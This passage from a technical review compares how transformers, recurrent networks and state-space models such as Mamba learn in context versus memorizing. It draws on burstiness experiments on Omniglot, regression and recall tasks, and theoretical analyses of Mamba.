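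Perceptrons could learn in context, and tended to, when the data were diverse enough. They did so when every sequence had a new regression task, and also when the tasks or clusters came from a large but finite set that they could have memorized instead.

A network that fails to learn in context when memorizing is impossible may still learn to do so from data it could have memorized, so ruling out memorizing is not always the best way to test for the ability. Tong and Pehlevan generated new clusters for every sequence, so that no label could be memorized. With eight examples in the context, all three architectures still learned the task. With 16 or more, all of them, including the transformers, only learned to guess between the labels in the context. However, the same architectures could learn in context with 16 examples when the clusters came from a large, fixed set. Tong and Pehlevan suggest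 that repeated clusters act as a curriculum that helps the network reach the in-context solution.

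## Thirteen architectures compared as burstiness rises

The 2022 comparison left open how recurrent networks respond to changes in burstiness. *Is Attention Required for ICL?* (Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2023) ran the Omniglot test on thirteen architectures at four values of P(bursty). It also tested the same architectures on three tasks in which memorizing could not help, so the study covers both whether each network can learn in context and whether it does so when memorizing is also possible.

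Two of the thirteen architectures are transformers, one based on GPT-2 and the other on Llama 2. The vanilla RNN, the LSTM and the GRU are recurrent. The two convolutional models are LightConv, which weights each past item only by its distance, and DynamicConv, which computes new weights from the current item at every step. The other six, S4, H3, Hyena, Mamba, RetNet and RWKV, are state-space models or close relatives. S4 is an older state-space model with fixed matrices. H3 and Hyena appeared between S4 and Mamba, and Hyena builds on long convolutions. RetNet and RWKV grew out of linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation and can run with a fixed-size state.

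Lee and colleagues copied only the designs and trained every network from scratch. Outside their language-modelling experiments, the largest network had about 530,000 parameters, so GPT-2 and Llama 2 here refer to very small networks, not the language models of those names.

### Tasks that only the context can solve

In the simplest task, associative recall, the prompt lists random pairs of symbols and then repeats the first symbol of one pair. After "a, 1, b, 3, c, 2, b" the answer is 3. The second task is noiseless linear regression with a new weight vector in every prompt. In the third, the network classifies points from several clusters in 16 dimensions, and every prompt has new cluster centres. Training prompts contained 32 examples. Each architecture had 27 runs per task and difficulty, one for each combination of three learning rates, three depths (4, 8 and 12 layers) and three random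 seeds.

Every architecture learned the easiest versions. With 20 symbols in the recall task, the best run of each scored at least 96% after 31 examples. The hardest version has 40 symbols, which form 20 pairs. In about a fifth of the prompts, the queried symbol has not appeared after 31 examples, so even a perfect learner scores about 80%. The best runs of the two transformers, H3, Hyena, Mamba, RetNet and RWKV all reached that score. The best LSTM scored 74%, the best GRU 71%, S4 64%, DynamicConv 61%, LightConv 53% and the vanilla RNN 40%.

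The architectures differed more on the other two tasks. In 20-dimensional regression, the mean squared error without any examples is about 19.5. After 31 examples, the best Llama 2, RetNet and Mamba runs reduced it to 0.03 or less and the best LSTM run to 4.4, but LightConv never got below 14. With eight clusters, where guessing gives 12.5% accuracy, the best S4 run reached 20% and the best vanilla RNN run 23%, compared with 53% for Llama 2. All thirteen architectures can therefore learn in context, but some can barely do it when the task is hard, even when they can't memorize.

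Lee and colleagues also tested the networks on up to 1,023 examples, far more than they were trained on. Llama 2's best run on 20-symbol recall fell from 100% to 5%, while the best LSTM stayed at 99%. Position encoding explains some of the transformers' decline. Transformers with no position encoding, or with fixed sinusoidal encoding, still scored 98% to 100% on the 40-symbol version in their best runs.

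### The Omniglot test at four levels of burstiness

For Omniglot, Lee and colleagues reused Chan and colleagues' training sequences and in-context test, where chance accuracy is 50%. They set P(bursty) to 0, 0.5, 0.9 or 1 and did not vary the number of classes. The whole experiment took 1,512 training runs, each with up to 12 layers and 100,000 steps.

Training accuracy was nearly perfect in every run, so the networks were not just guessing between the two repeated labels. A network that stayed at chance on new characters must therefore have memorized the labels. Lee and colleagues did not measure memorization separately, so this conclusion rests on the training accuracy.

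With no bursty sequences, no architecture learned in context. Even the best runs scored between about 46% and 54%, which gives an idea of the noise in the test.

At a P(bursty) of 0.5, Llama 2 and Hyena readily learned in context. Their accuracy, averaged over all runs, peaked at 77% and 70% respectively. Llama 2's best run reached 93% within 10,000 steps but fell to 73% by step 50,000. Half of the training sequences at this level can only be solved from memory, so training still strongly favored memorization after the network had learned to use the context.

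At a burstiness of 0.9, Llama 2's average peaked at 91% and Hyena's at 90%, and GPT-2, Mamba, H3 and RWKV also consistently learned in context. At a burstiness of 1, the final averages were 94% for Llama 2, 90% for Hyena, 89% for GPT-2 and 77% for H3. RetNet, S4, the two convolutional networks and the three recurrent networks still mostly memorized.

The table sets these results beside average accuracy on the hardest recall task, where memorizing is impossible and the ceiling is about 80%.

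| Architecture | Recall with 40 symbols, average of runs | Lowest tested P(bursty) at which it usually learned in context | Best run at P(bursty) 0.9, highest accuracy | Same run after 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 80% | 0.5 | 95% | 90% |
| Hyena | 74% | 0.5 | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-2 | 79% | 0.9 | 94% | 70% |
| Mamba | 80% | 0.9 | 94% | 93% |
| H3 | 69% | 0.9 | 93% | 84% |
| RWKV | 55% | 0.9 | 79% | 55% |
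| RetNet | 80% | none | 88% | 80% |
| GRU | 24% | none | 82% | 57% |
| Vanilla RNN | 11% | none | 68% | 53% |
| LSTM | 16% | none | 67% | 48% |
| S4 | 48% | none | 56% | 50% |
| DynamicConv | 48% | none | 55% | 53% |
| LightConv | 32% | none | 54% | 50% |

The effect of burstiness clearly depended on architecture. Raising P(bursty) from 0.5 to 0.9 increased Hyena's highest average by 20 points and Llama 2's by 14, and GPT-2 went from usually memorizing to usually learning in context. The same increase barely changed the behavior of a typical RetNet or LSTM. Tong and Pehlevan found something similar for task diversity, where perceptrons switched to in-context learning at a higher level than transformers. The experiment tested only three levels of P(bursty) above zero, too few to locate exactly where each architecture switches.

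RetNet is the most surprising case. It did as well as the transformers on recall and had the second-lowest average regression error, after Llama 2, yet on Omniglot it learned in context in only 2 of 108 runs. In both runs this took about 30,000 steps, whereas the other architectures that had done well on the first three tasks needed fewer than 10,000. RetNet seems able to learn in context but has a strong tendency to memorize. It may also be weak at matching items that are similar but not identical, which both Omniglot and the eight-cluster task require. On the eight-cluster task it averaged 37%, compared with 52% to 54% for Llama 2, RWKV and Mamba.

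LightConv was the only architecture that never learned in context on Omniglot. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because its weights stay the same at every step, while DynamicConv's change. The evidence for this is thin. DynamicConv was no better than chance at a burstiness of 0.9, and its best run at 1 scored only 61% after 90,000 steps. S4 also has fixed matrices, but its best run at 1 had reached 72% by then, so fixed weights do not make in-context learning impossible, though they may well be a handicap.

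### The gap between the two transformers

GPT-2 and Llama 2 both use attention, so the difference between them at a P(bursty) of 0.5 must come from something else. They differ mainly in their activation functions and in how they encode position. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position. Llama 2 uses rotary embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so the attention score between two items also depends on how far apart they are.

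Lee and colleagues guess that rotary embeddings favour in-context learning. This would make sense if the networks rely on induction heads, in which each label first attends to the image just before it. With rotary embeddings, one step back is the same rotation everywhere in the sequence, but a network with learned position vectors has to learn the relation separately for each position.

Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation on Omniglot, and some of their other results are evidence against it. In the eight-cluster task, where memorizing is impossible, GPT-2 averaged 24% and Llama 2 averaged 52%. But when they built transformers that differed only in position encoding, those with learned positions averaged 51% and those with rotary embeddings averaged 54%. Something else about GPT-2, perhaps its activation function or an implementation detail, must have caused most of the gap in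 that task, and it could also have caused the gap on Omniglot.

A further experiment joined each image and its label into a single input, so that the network no longer had to connect one position with the next. At a P(bursty) of 0.9, transformers with learned positions averaged 91% on new characters, and those with no position encoding averaged about 85%. Learned positions therefore don't push a transformer towards memorizing in general, though they may still make the first step of an induction head harder. How the image and label were joined made a bigger difference than position encoding. When Lee and colleagues added the two vectors instead of placing them side by side, the averages fell to about 67% with or without position encoding.

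A direct test would replace GPT-2's position vectors with rotary embeddings, change nothing else and repeat the Omniglot runs at 0.5. *Can Custom Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) similarly builds hybrids from parts of GPT-2, Llama and Mamba, but tests them on simple function-learning tasks, not on a choice between context and memory.

### The conflict over recurrent networks

Lee and colleagues report that all three recurrent networks learned in context at a P(bursty) of 0.9 and 1, and that the GRU also did so at 0.5, where its best run reached 69%. They say this contradicts the results of Chan and colleagues, who found that none of their 60 recurrent runs at 0.9 did better than chance.

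The two results are closer than they seem. At a P(bursty) of 0.9, the best LSTM reached 67% and the best vanilla RNN 68%, both around step 30,000, but both were back near chance by the end of training, so anyone comparing only final scores would have counted them as failures. The GRU peaked at 82%, but the 2022 experiment did not include one. Recurrent networks succeeded most clearly at a P(bursty) of 1, where the best GRU scored 85% and the best LSTM 74% after 90,000 steps, but Chan and colleagues did not train them at that level.

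The successes were also rare. Averaged over all runs, the recurrent networks failed at every level, and Lee and colleagues put the successful runs down to luck with the settings. If an architecture succeeds in a fraction $p$ of runs, the chance that $n$ independent runs all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Lee and colleagues give a success count only for RetNet, but it shows how easily an experiment can miss a rare success. Chan and colleagues trained 30 LSTMs and 30 vanilla RNNs. For an architecture with RetNet's success rate, the chance of 30 failures in a row is

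$$\left(1 - \tfrac{2}{108}\right)^{30} \approx 0.57.$$

More often than not, then, an experiment with 30 runs would find nothing.

This figure is probably somewhat too high for the 2022 experiment. The 108 runs appear to be 27 at each of the four levels, and no architecture succeeded in the 27 with no bursty sequences. Without those, RetNet succeeded in 2 of 81 runs, which gives a 47% chance of 30 failures. At least one of the two successes came at a P(bursty) of 0.9, the level used in 2022. If one of the 27 runs at that level succeeded, the chance of 30 failures is 32%, and if two did, it is 10%. On the other hand, Chan and colleagues drew their learning rates from a far wider range than the 0.0001 to 0.001 that Lee and colleagues tried, so well under 30 of their runs may have had a realistic chance of success.

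Chan and colleagues were therefore right that recurrent networks usually fail on this data, but their experiment could not show that they always do. The later results also make training time a more likely explanation for the LSTMs' failure to learn the three-step rule. Lee and colleagues' best recurrent runs at 0.9 were still at or near chance after 10,000 training steps of 128 sequences each. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield trained for 5,000 steps of the same size, although on a different task and with a different network.

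### What averages and best runs measure

An architecture's best run shows that it can reach a given accuracy on the data with at least one combination of settings, but not how often it does so. Ranking architectures by their best runs can therefore mislead. At a P(bursty) of 0.9, the best GRU run (82%) and the best RetNet run (88%) both beat the best RWKV run (79%), yet RWKV was the only one of the three that usually learned in context.

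An average over runs is a better guide to what an architecture tends to do, but it is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose a run either succeeds and scores 95% or fails and scores 50%. Llama 2's average of 77% at a P(bursty) of 0.5 would then mean that 60% of runs succeeded. But the same average could come from 27 runs that all scored 77%. Rare successes also barely change the average. Even if both of RetNet's successes had come at a P(bursty) of 0.9 and scored 88%, its average there would have been about 53%, which is within the noise of the test. Reporting the share of runs that clearly beat chance at each level would have settled these questions.

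Averages also depend on which settings the experimenters include. A 12-layer LSTM with a poor learning rate counts as much as a 4-layer LSTM with a good one, although a practitioner would discard the first. All thirteen architectures used the same three learning rates, which may not have suited recurrent networks as well as transformers.

The architectures also differed in parameter count. At the standard width of 64, the largest GRU had about 200,000 parameters and the largest RetNet 530,000. Lee and colleagues therefore added runs with the six smallest architectures enlarged to about 500,000 parameters. The enlarged LSTM, for example, had 4 layers of width 128, and the enlarged vanilla RNN had 5 layers of width 224. These runs make it less likely that the recurrent networks failed because they were too small, but depth and width changed together, so the runs cannot separate their effects.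 Size is also a poor explanation for the overall pattern, since RetNet had the most parameters and almost always memorized.

Training length may matter more for some architectures than for others. At a P(bursty) of 1, S4's best run was at chance after 20,000 steps, at 65% after 60,000 and at 72% after 90,000. It was still improving near the end, so longer training might have moved S4 out of the group that appears to memorize. At 0.9, longer training would probably have made the recurrent networks worse, as they had already lost most of what they had learned.

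### Experiments since then

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this comparison of architectures across levels of burstiness. The closest work varies either architecture or burstiness, but not both. Bratulić and colleagues confirmed that more burstiness improves in-context learning in a transformer. They compared contexts in which the query's class appears three times with contexts in which it appears once and no class repeats. Bursty sequences slowed memorization early in training, but the model eventually remembered the training classes equally well at every level of burstiness.

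*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) also uses Omniglot, but its main experiments use two-layer, attention-only transformers, and the query's class is always in the context. *Probing In-Context Learning* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares two transformers, Hyena and Mamba and finds large differences between them, but its tasks are regression and predicting dynamical systems, where burstiness plays no part. The ranking by burstiness therefore still rests on one study of small networks that used one image collection.

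### Language models trained on short stories

The Omniglot sequences are artificial, so Lee and colleagues also trained each architecture as a small language model with about 33 million parameters. They used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and trained each model on 5.12 billion tokens in sequences of 512.

They measured in-context learning with a score from Olsson and colleagues' *In-context learning and induction heads* (2022). The score is the average loss on the 500th token minus the average loss on the 50th. A more negative score is better, because a network that makes good use of a longer context predicts the later token better. For example, a loss of 2.0 at the 50th token and 1.7 at the 500th gives a score of −0.3. The score measures improvement within a sequence, so a poor language model can still score well.

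The two transformers and Mamba had the best in-context scores, followed by RWKV, RetNet, H3 and Hyena. Apart from RetNet, these are the architectures that usually learned in context on Omniglot. The LSTM had a much better in-context score than DynamicConv, even though their validation losses were about the same. The scores do not exactly match the results on the other tasks. S4 and H3 had almost the same score, but H3 did far better on Omniglot and on the three tasks that can be solved only by using the context.

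In most architectures, the score improved abruptly during training. Olsson and colleagues saw the same jump in transformers and found that induction heads formed at that time. Most of the thirteen architectures have no attention heads, so either a different mechanism produces their jump or they do the matching that induction heads do by other means. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) reports a similar jump in a GRU trained on artificial sequences. By the end of training, the GRU predicted every position in new sequences of the same kind about as well as a transformer did. An abrupt improvement is therefore not good evidence that a network has formed induction heads. These results concern better prediction from a longer context, a much broader ability than learning a new label from examples.

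Lee and colleagues also tried a task closer to ordinary prompting. They wrote 200 pairs of sentences such as "Lilly ate ice cream. Lilly is happy." and asked the story models to finish the last pair in a series with "happy" or "sad". In nearly every architecture, accuracy rose with the first few examples and then levelled off. Lee and colleagues think the examples mostly taught the models that the answer was one of those two words, but not which one. When they swapped the two words in every example, so that the models could get the right answer only from the context, most architectures failed. Hyena was the exception and improved steadily up to five examples of each kind. But its accuracy in the ordinary version peaked early and then declined, and they could not reconcile the two results.

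## Mamba and other state-space models as in-context learners

On the Omniglot test, Mamba usually learned in context, while S4 usually memorized. Both are state-space models, so the difference probably comes from the input-dependent gates and short convolution that Mamba adds.

### How Mamba stores and retrieves a pair

Mamba's update has the usual state-space form, with matrices that change from step to step:

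$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t.$$

Here $A_t$ sets how much of the old state survives, $B_t$ how the new input enters, and $C_t$ what the model reads out. The step size that Mamba computes from each input is $\Delta_t = \ln(1+e^{z_t})$, where $z_t$ is a learned weighted sum of that input. The decay is then $A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$, with a learned negative $A$. If $A = -1$, as several proofs about Mamba assume, the update becomes

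$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,u_t, \qquad g_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}},$$

where $u_t$ is the new content. A gate $g_t$ near 0 ignores the input and leaves the state as it was, and a gate near 1 overwrites the state. Before this update, the convolution replaces each item with a weighted sum of itself and the items just before it, usually three of them, and passes the result through a nonlinear function.

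Suppose a sequence contains a drawing of gimel, its label +1, a drawing of psi, its label −1, and then a query. At the label +1, the convolution mixes in the preceding drawing, so one position carries both. Learned projections turn the drawing into a key, say (1, 0), and the layer writes the key multiplied by the label to its state. With a gate of 0.5, the state becomes (0.5, 0). Psi has the key (0, 1) and the label −1. Writing this pair with the same gate halves the old state and adds (0, −0.5), which gives (0.25, −0.5). If the gate stays near 0 at the drawings, the state barely changes there.

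A gimel query produces the vector (1, 0). Its product with the state is 0.25, which is positive, so the network answers +1. A psi query gives −0.5, so the network answers −1. The value stored for gimel, the older pair, is already smaller in magnitude, and every further write at this strength would halve it again. If the two keys overlapped, each reading would also include part of the other label, which is one reason lookup gets harder as pairs accumulate.

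For $n$ pairs with keys $k_i$ and labels $y_i$, the reading for a query $q$ is, apart from a factor for the query's own gate,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i\, y_i\,(k_i \cdot q), \qquad G_i = g_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{n} (1-g_j).$$

In *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that their Mamba model without the weights $G_i$ is linear attention. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, the step that normally concentrates attention on the best matches.

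A single Mamba layer can attach each label to its image with its convolution and do the matching with its state, whereas an induction head needs two attention layers for this. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, tested this difference on a task in which the outcome of each choice arrives 16 steps later. One-layer transformers failed, and two-layer transformers succeeded once their context was long enough. Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba with a simpler gate, improved only when its convolution covered 17 items, enough to reach back to the choice, and adding a second layer did not reduce the width it needed. The usual width of four is more than enough for Omniglot, where the label directly follows the image. It would also just reach the label in Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's three-step rule, which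 they did not try with Mamba.

The built-in convolution may explain part of Mamba's success on Omniglot. According to Bratulić and colleagues, a transformer has to learn storing and matching together, while Mamba starts with a mechanism for storing. The other attention-free networks that usually learned in context on that test, Hyena, H3 and RWKV, also mix neighbouring items by design, but RetNet, which usually memorized, does not. This evidence is only suggestive because Lee and colleagues did not train Mamba without its convolution.

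The gates also matter. When Arda and colleagues replaced the fixed delay with a lookup among 32 keys, a two-layer Mamba-2 did well, though it needed a much wider state than attention did. A version with fixed gates and a simpler way of writing to the state scored far below the best possible.

### Comparisons from 2024

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?*, trained Mamba, S4 and a GPT-2-style transformer, each with about 9.5 million parameters, on linear regression in 20 dimensions. Every prompt had a new weight vector and 40 examples. Mamba and the transformer were both nearly as accurate as least squares, the standard method, while S4 did much worse. With more than 40 examples, Mamba's predictions got worse in all three runs, but the transformer's stayed accurate in two of three.

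Grazzi and colleagues also trained on functions computed by small neural networks and by decision trees, with 100 examples per prompt. Mamba and the transformer performed about equally well, except that two of the three transformer runs did substantially better on decision trees. To see how the networks reached their answers, the researchers converted each layer's output into a prediction. In regression, the error fell steadily from layer to layer in both architectures, which is consistent with each layer refining the previous estimate. On decision trees, the error stayed high for more than half of the layers. When Mamba received 160 regression examples, its middle layers produced good predictions, but the later layers made them worse.

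In *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, Park, Park and colleagues (2024) compared the architectures at equal training computation on a wider range of tasks. They also found Mamba about as good as the transformer on regression and weaker on decision trees. To isolate the effect of input-dependent gates, they put S4's fixed update inside Mamba's block. In linear regression, this hybrid performed much closer to Mamba than to plain S4, so most of S4's deficit came from lacking the multiplications and other parts around Mamba's state update. The fixed matrices, to which Grazzi and colleagues had attributed the deficit, mattered more in harder tasks such as decision trees.

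Mamba outperformed transformers most clearly on sparse parity. Each input is a list of ten numbers, all +1 or −1, and the output is the product of two of them. The network has to infer from examples which two. A two-layer Mamba learned this, but transformers with up to 24 layers did no better than guessing after a million training steps. The version of Mamba with S4's fixed update also solved it, so input-dependent gates can't be the reason. A transformer with one Mamba block in front learned parity almost as efficiently as Mamba. But there are only 45 ways to choose two positions out of ten, so a network could store all 45 functions and use the examples to pick one. The result therefore shows that Mamba can use its context, but not that it can learn a function it wasn't trained on.

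The results reversed on retrieval. Park and colleagues gave four-layer networks 32 random pairs of vectors and asked for the partners of 16 of them. Mamba's error was hundreds of thousands of times the transformer's. Their hybrid, MambaFormer, alternates attention with Mamba blocks and starts with a Mamba block instead of a position encoding. It nearly matched the transformer on retrieval and learned parity as quickly as Mamba. A second hybrid without the initial Mamba block learned parity more slowly.

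They also trained on two artificial languages. One was Xie and colleagues' GINC, where the network recognizes which of five familiar patterns a text follows. In the other, RegBench, each problem contains strings from a randomly generated language, and a prediction counts as correct if that language allows it.

| Test | LSTM | Transformer | Mamba | MambaFormer | Second hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
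| Vector retrieval, squared error | not tested | 0.0000002 | 0.15 | 0.0000004 | not tested |
| GINC, accuracy | 96.4% | 84.2% | 87.1% | 79.6% | 85.0% |
| RegBench after 15 passes over the data | 51.0% | 92.6% | 69.4% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| RegBench after 120 passes | 73.5% | 98.9% | 87.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The margins of error on GINC are too wide to rank Mamba, the transformer and the hybrids. On RegBench the gap between Mamba and the transformer halved with longer training, so the early scores partly reflect slower learning. The hybrids needed no extra training.

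Most of these tasks, and most of those in the theory that followed, can be solved only from the context. They show what Mamba can do, but none of them varied burstiness, so they can't show how much burstiness Mamba needs before it stops memorizing.

### What a single layer learns in linear regression

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression*, proved what gradient descent does to a one-layer Mamba on noise-free regression. Each prompt had a new random weight vector $w$, so the network had no fixed tasks to memorize. They joined each input to its output, which removed the need for a convolution, and held the forget gate constant. Training changed only the matrices that write to the state and read from it. With $N$ examples, the trained layer builds an estimate $s$ of the weight vector by

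$$s_i = s_{i-1} + (1-\alpha)(\beta\, y_i x_i - s_{i-1}), \qquad \alpha = 2^{-1/N},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant that corrects the scale. The prediction is, up to another constant close to 1, the product of $s_N$ and the query. This works because $y_i x_i$ equals $w$ on average. The choice of $\alpha$ gives the oldest example about half the weight of the newest.

Jiang and colleagues call this a variant of online gradient descent, which adjusts an estimate after every example. The term fits only loosely, because ordinary online gradient descent compares the current prediction with $y_i$ and corrects the error, while this layer takes a weighted average of the $y_i x_i$ without calculating any prediction error. A one-layer transformer with linear attention learns a plain average of the same terms, so the two differ only in how much weight they give recent examples.

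The proof bounds the loss by $3d(d+1)/(2N)$ in $d$ dimensions. With $d = 4$ and $N = 50$, the values in their simulation, the bound is 0.6, compared with a loss of 2 for a network that always outputs zero. The measured loss stayed below the bound. But least squares would recover $w$ exactly from four noise-free examples, so a single layer is far from optimal. Grazzi and colleagues' 24-layer Mamba came close to least squares, and its gradual improvement from layer to layer suggests that its depth explains the better result.

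Jiang and colleagues also argue that S4 cannot truly learn in context, because its output is a fixed linear combination of its inputs. This is true of an S4 layer on its own, which cannot multiply an example's input by its output, but not of whole networks, which have nonlinear steps between layers. Lee and colleagues' S4 networks learned the easier recall task almost perfectly.

Arda and colleagues tested whether Mamba's preference for recent examples is a limit on what it can do. They trained one-layer transformers and Mamba-2 networks on two estimation tasks. The best method weights all past observations equally in one task and gives exponentially less weight to older observations in the other. They scored each network by its regret, which is its total error over the sequence minus that of the best possible predictor. Mamba-2's regret was 1.9 times the transformer's on the equal-weight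 task, while the transformer's was 4.3 times Mamba-2's on the other.

They then changed only the starting weights, so that each network began with a bias towards the pattern that suited the other. Both gaps largely closed. Both architectures could therefore represent either solution, but training from random weights led each to the one it learned more easily. RetNet's results on Omniglot had suggested the same difference between what an architecture can do and what it tends to do, but this experiment showed it directly. The networks could not memorize tasks here, so the experiment doesn't show whether different starting weights could also make a network that memorizes learn in context instead.

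A preference for recent items can help when recent items are more informative. Liu and colleagues, for instance, found that Mamba predicted nonlinear dynamical systems especially well, and with less computation than transformers.

### Nonlinear targets with a few relevant directions

Oh, Huang and Suzuki (2025), in *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning*, studied a harder kind of regression, in which the output is a curved function of a single combination of the inputs:

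$$y = g(\beta \cdot x) + \text{noise}.$$

The inputs have $d$ coordinates, but the direction $\beta$ uses only $r$ of them. All tasks share the polynomial $g$ and the set of relevant coordinates, so the network can learn both during training and store them in its weights. The direction changes with every prompt, so the network has to learn it in context from the examples.

A linear layer averages $yx$, which can fail here. With normally distributed inputs and the function used in the experiments, $g(z) = (z^3-3z)/\sqrt{6}$, the average of $yx$ is zero whatever the direction $\beta$, but the average of $y^3x$ is nonzero and points along $\beta$. Mamba's gate depends on the label, so the layer weights each example by a nonlinear function of $y$ before averaging, which can supply a term like $y^3x$.

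Oh and colleagues proved that a simplified Mamba trained by gradient descent exploits this. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a test prompt of about $r^3$ examples is enough, or $r^6$ if $g$ is symmetric around zero. Earlier work showed that softmax transformers achieve a similar rate. The known guarantee for linear transformers is worse for complicated curves because the number of examples it requires grows with the degree of the polynomial.

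The proof also requires a minimum number of training tasks, which connects it to task diversity. That number is sufficient but probably far higher than necessary, so it does not locate a diversity threshold. The condition on prompt length shows how loose these requirements are. Ignoring constants, it requires training prompts of more than $10^{14}$ examples for the dimensions in the paper's experiment ($d = 32$ and $r = 8$), where 64 examples were enough in practice.

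The experiment compared a 12-layer Mamba with a 6-layer GPT-2 of similar size, each trained with its ordinary method. The two predicted about equally well, and both beat a standard kernel method, even when that method received only the relevant coordinates. Raising $r$ from 8 to 16 made both networks' predictions worse, but changing $d$ made little difference.

When Oh and colleagues shortened the training prompts to 16 examples, the transformer, GPT-2, got much worse and Mamba hardly changed. They take this as a sign that Mamba needs less training data. But the test prompts had up to 40 examples, so GPT-2 may have done worse because its position vectors for examples after the 16th were never trained.

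### Prompts with misleading examples

Gates should be most useful when a prompt contains irrelevant examples. Park and colleagues tested this in regression. When they replaced 90% of the examples in a long prompt with the same dummy pair, Mamba did better than the transformer. The transformer did better when the dummies varied and made up half of a shorter prompt. Mamba may have lost its advantage because varied dummies are harder for a gate to filter out than a fixed one.

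Li and colleagues proved a related result for classification. Each input contains one of several patterns, and a task assigns +1 to one pattern and −1 to another. Across the training tasks, each pattern gets both labels equally often, so it has no fixed label to memorize. The test includes tasks absent from training. Some examples also contain an outlier, an extra pattern that makes the label unreliable, and during training these examples have random labels.

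One theoretical analysis compared a one-layer Mamba with the same layer without its gate, which is a linear transformer. The linear transformer's guarantee of in-context learning holds only if fewer than half of the examples in the test prompt contain outliers. Mamba's guarantee can hold for almost any share, provided that training included enough outliers and that those in the test resemble them. However, Mamba's guarantee requires more training, by a factor proportional to the number of examples in a prompt. These conditions are sufficient, so the proof alone does not show that a linear transformer must fail when more than half of the examples contain outliers.

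In simulations with 20 examples per prompt, Mamba's error was below 1% even when nearly 80% of the examples contained outliers, while the linear transformer's error was large above 50%. The trained Mamba gave more attention to examples that shared the query's pattern, as an induction head would. Its gate was close to 0 for outliers, and for clean examples it fell roughly exponentially with distance from the query.

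The advantage was smaller on SST-2, a set of movie reviews labelled as positive or negative. Li and colleagues inserted the phrase "James Bond" into six of the eight examples in each prompt. They compared three-layer networks on prompts with these outliers in different places.

| Position of the outliers | Mamba | Linear transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest from the query | 74.1% | 70.2% |
| Random | 73.9% | 70.0% |
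| Closest to the query | 72.0% | 69.8% |

Li and colleagues attribute Mamba's lower score in the last row to it giving more weight to nearby examples. But if the gate ignored outliers completely, they could not push clean examples out of the state, so on real text the gate probably ignored them only partly. The reviews are also a weaker test of in-context learning than the simulations. If "positive" and "negative" keep their usual meaning in every prompt, a network can learn to recognize sentiment during training and answer without using the examples.

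These proofs and tests compare Mamba with a linear transformer, not the softmax transformer that most language models use. Li and colleagues acknowledge that large transformers can resist outliers with suitable training and prompts.

### What the convolution makes harder

The convolution that joins a label to its image also makes the order of items hard to ignore. It weights each item by its position, so 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 produce different mixtures. In *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (2025), Chen, Lin and colleagues designed a task to test this. Each sequence contains five different orderings of the same three numbers. The network then sees one of them in reverse and has to give the position of the original. Unrelated numbers separate this query from the rest, so the convolution alone cannot reach the answer.

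Mamba memorized its training sequences, scoring 100% on them but no better than chance on new ones, even when the new sequences used familiar numbers. A transformer trained on the same data learned to match reversed sequences. So did a modified Mamba with a position encoding and a bypass that passed the items to the state update before the convolution mixed them. The state update could therefore do the matching, but in the original Mamba the convolution had obscured the information it needed.

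Chen and colleagues also traced how information moves through Mamba, using a task in which pairs of symbols stand for rules that the network learns in training. They found that the convolution carried the information and the state contributed almost nothing. Cutting the routes through the state from the relevant symbols to later positions barely changed the answers, but replacing the convolution's output with its output for a different pair of symbols changed nearly all the answers to match that pair.

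That task tests stored rules, and all the relevant symbols are close together. An Omniglot sequence with eight pairs is too long for the convolution alone unless the network has several layers, so Mamba would have to use its state to match a distant image. The fixed order of image and label should suit the convolution well. Still, the interventions give reason not to assume that a Mamba network uses its state when it solves a short task.

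### Few-shot tasks in language models

Grazzi and colleagues also tested language models, whose training does not require in-context learning, on 27 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, with five examples in each prompt. Mamba's accuracy rose with model size, from 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The largest Mamba roughly matched GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter transformer, and came close to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. At similar sizes, Mamba consistently beat RWKV, which had trained on the same collection of text.

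Some of these tasks, such as naming capitals, use knowledge stored in the model's weights, so the scores measure something closer to Xie and colleagues' task recognition than to learning new labels.

Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues made a larger comparison, with 8-billion-parameter models, in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024). Chen and colleagues cite it as evidence that Mamba's in-context learning falls short of a transformer's. According to *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026), both that study and the 2026 report on the newer Olmo Hybrid show that hybrid models, which have both kinds of layer, can outperform pure transformers on standard benchmarks.

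### Recall in language models trained on the same text

Li and Merrill made the most closely controlled recent comparison, though they measured how well models predict each token rather than their few-shot accuracy. They compared Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, with Olmo Hybrid, which has the same size and tokenizer and closely matched training data. The hybrid's recurrent layers use Gated DeltaNet rather than Mamba. Gated DeltaNet is a related design that partly erases what the state already holds under a key before writing a new value there.

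The hybrid predicted most kinds of token better than the transformer did. Its advantage averaged 0.038 nats on content words such as nouns and verbs, and 0.024 on function words such as "the" and "of". A nat is a unit of log-probability, so 0.038 means the hybrid gave the correct word about 4% more probability. The advantage almost vanished when the next token completed a long phrase that had already appeared in the text. In artificial tests, the hybrid was better than the transformer at tracking which person had which role, but worse at closing an open bracket.

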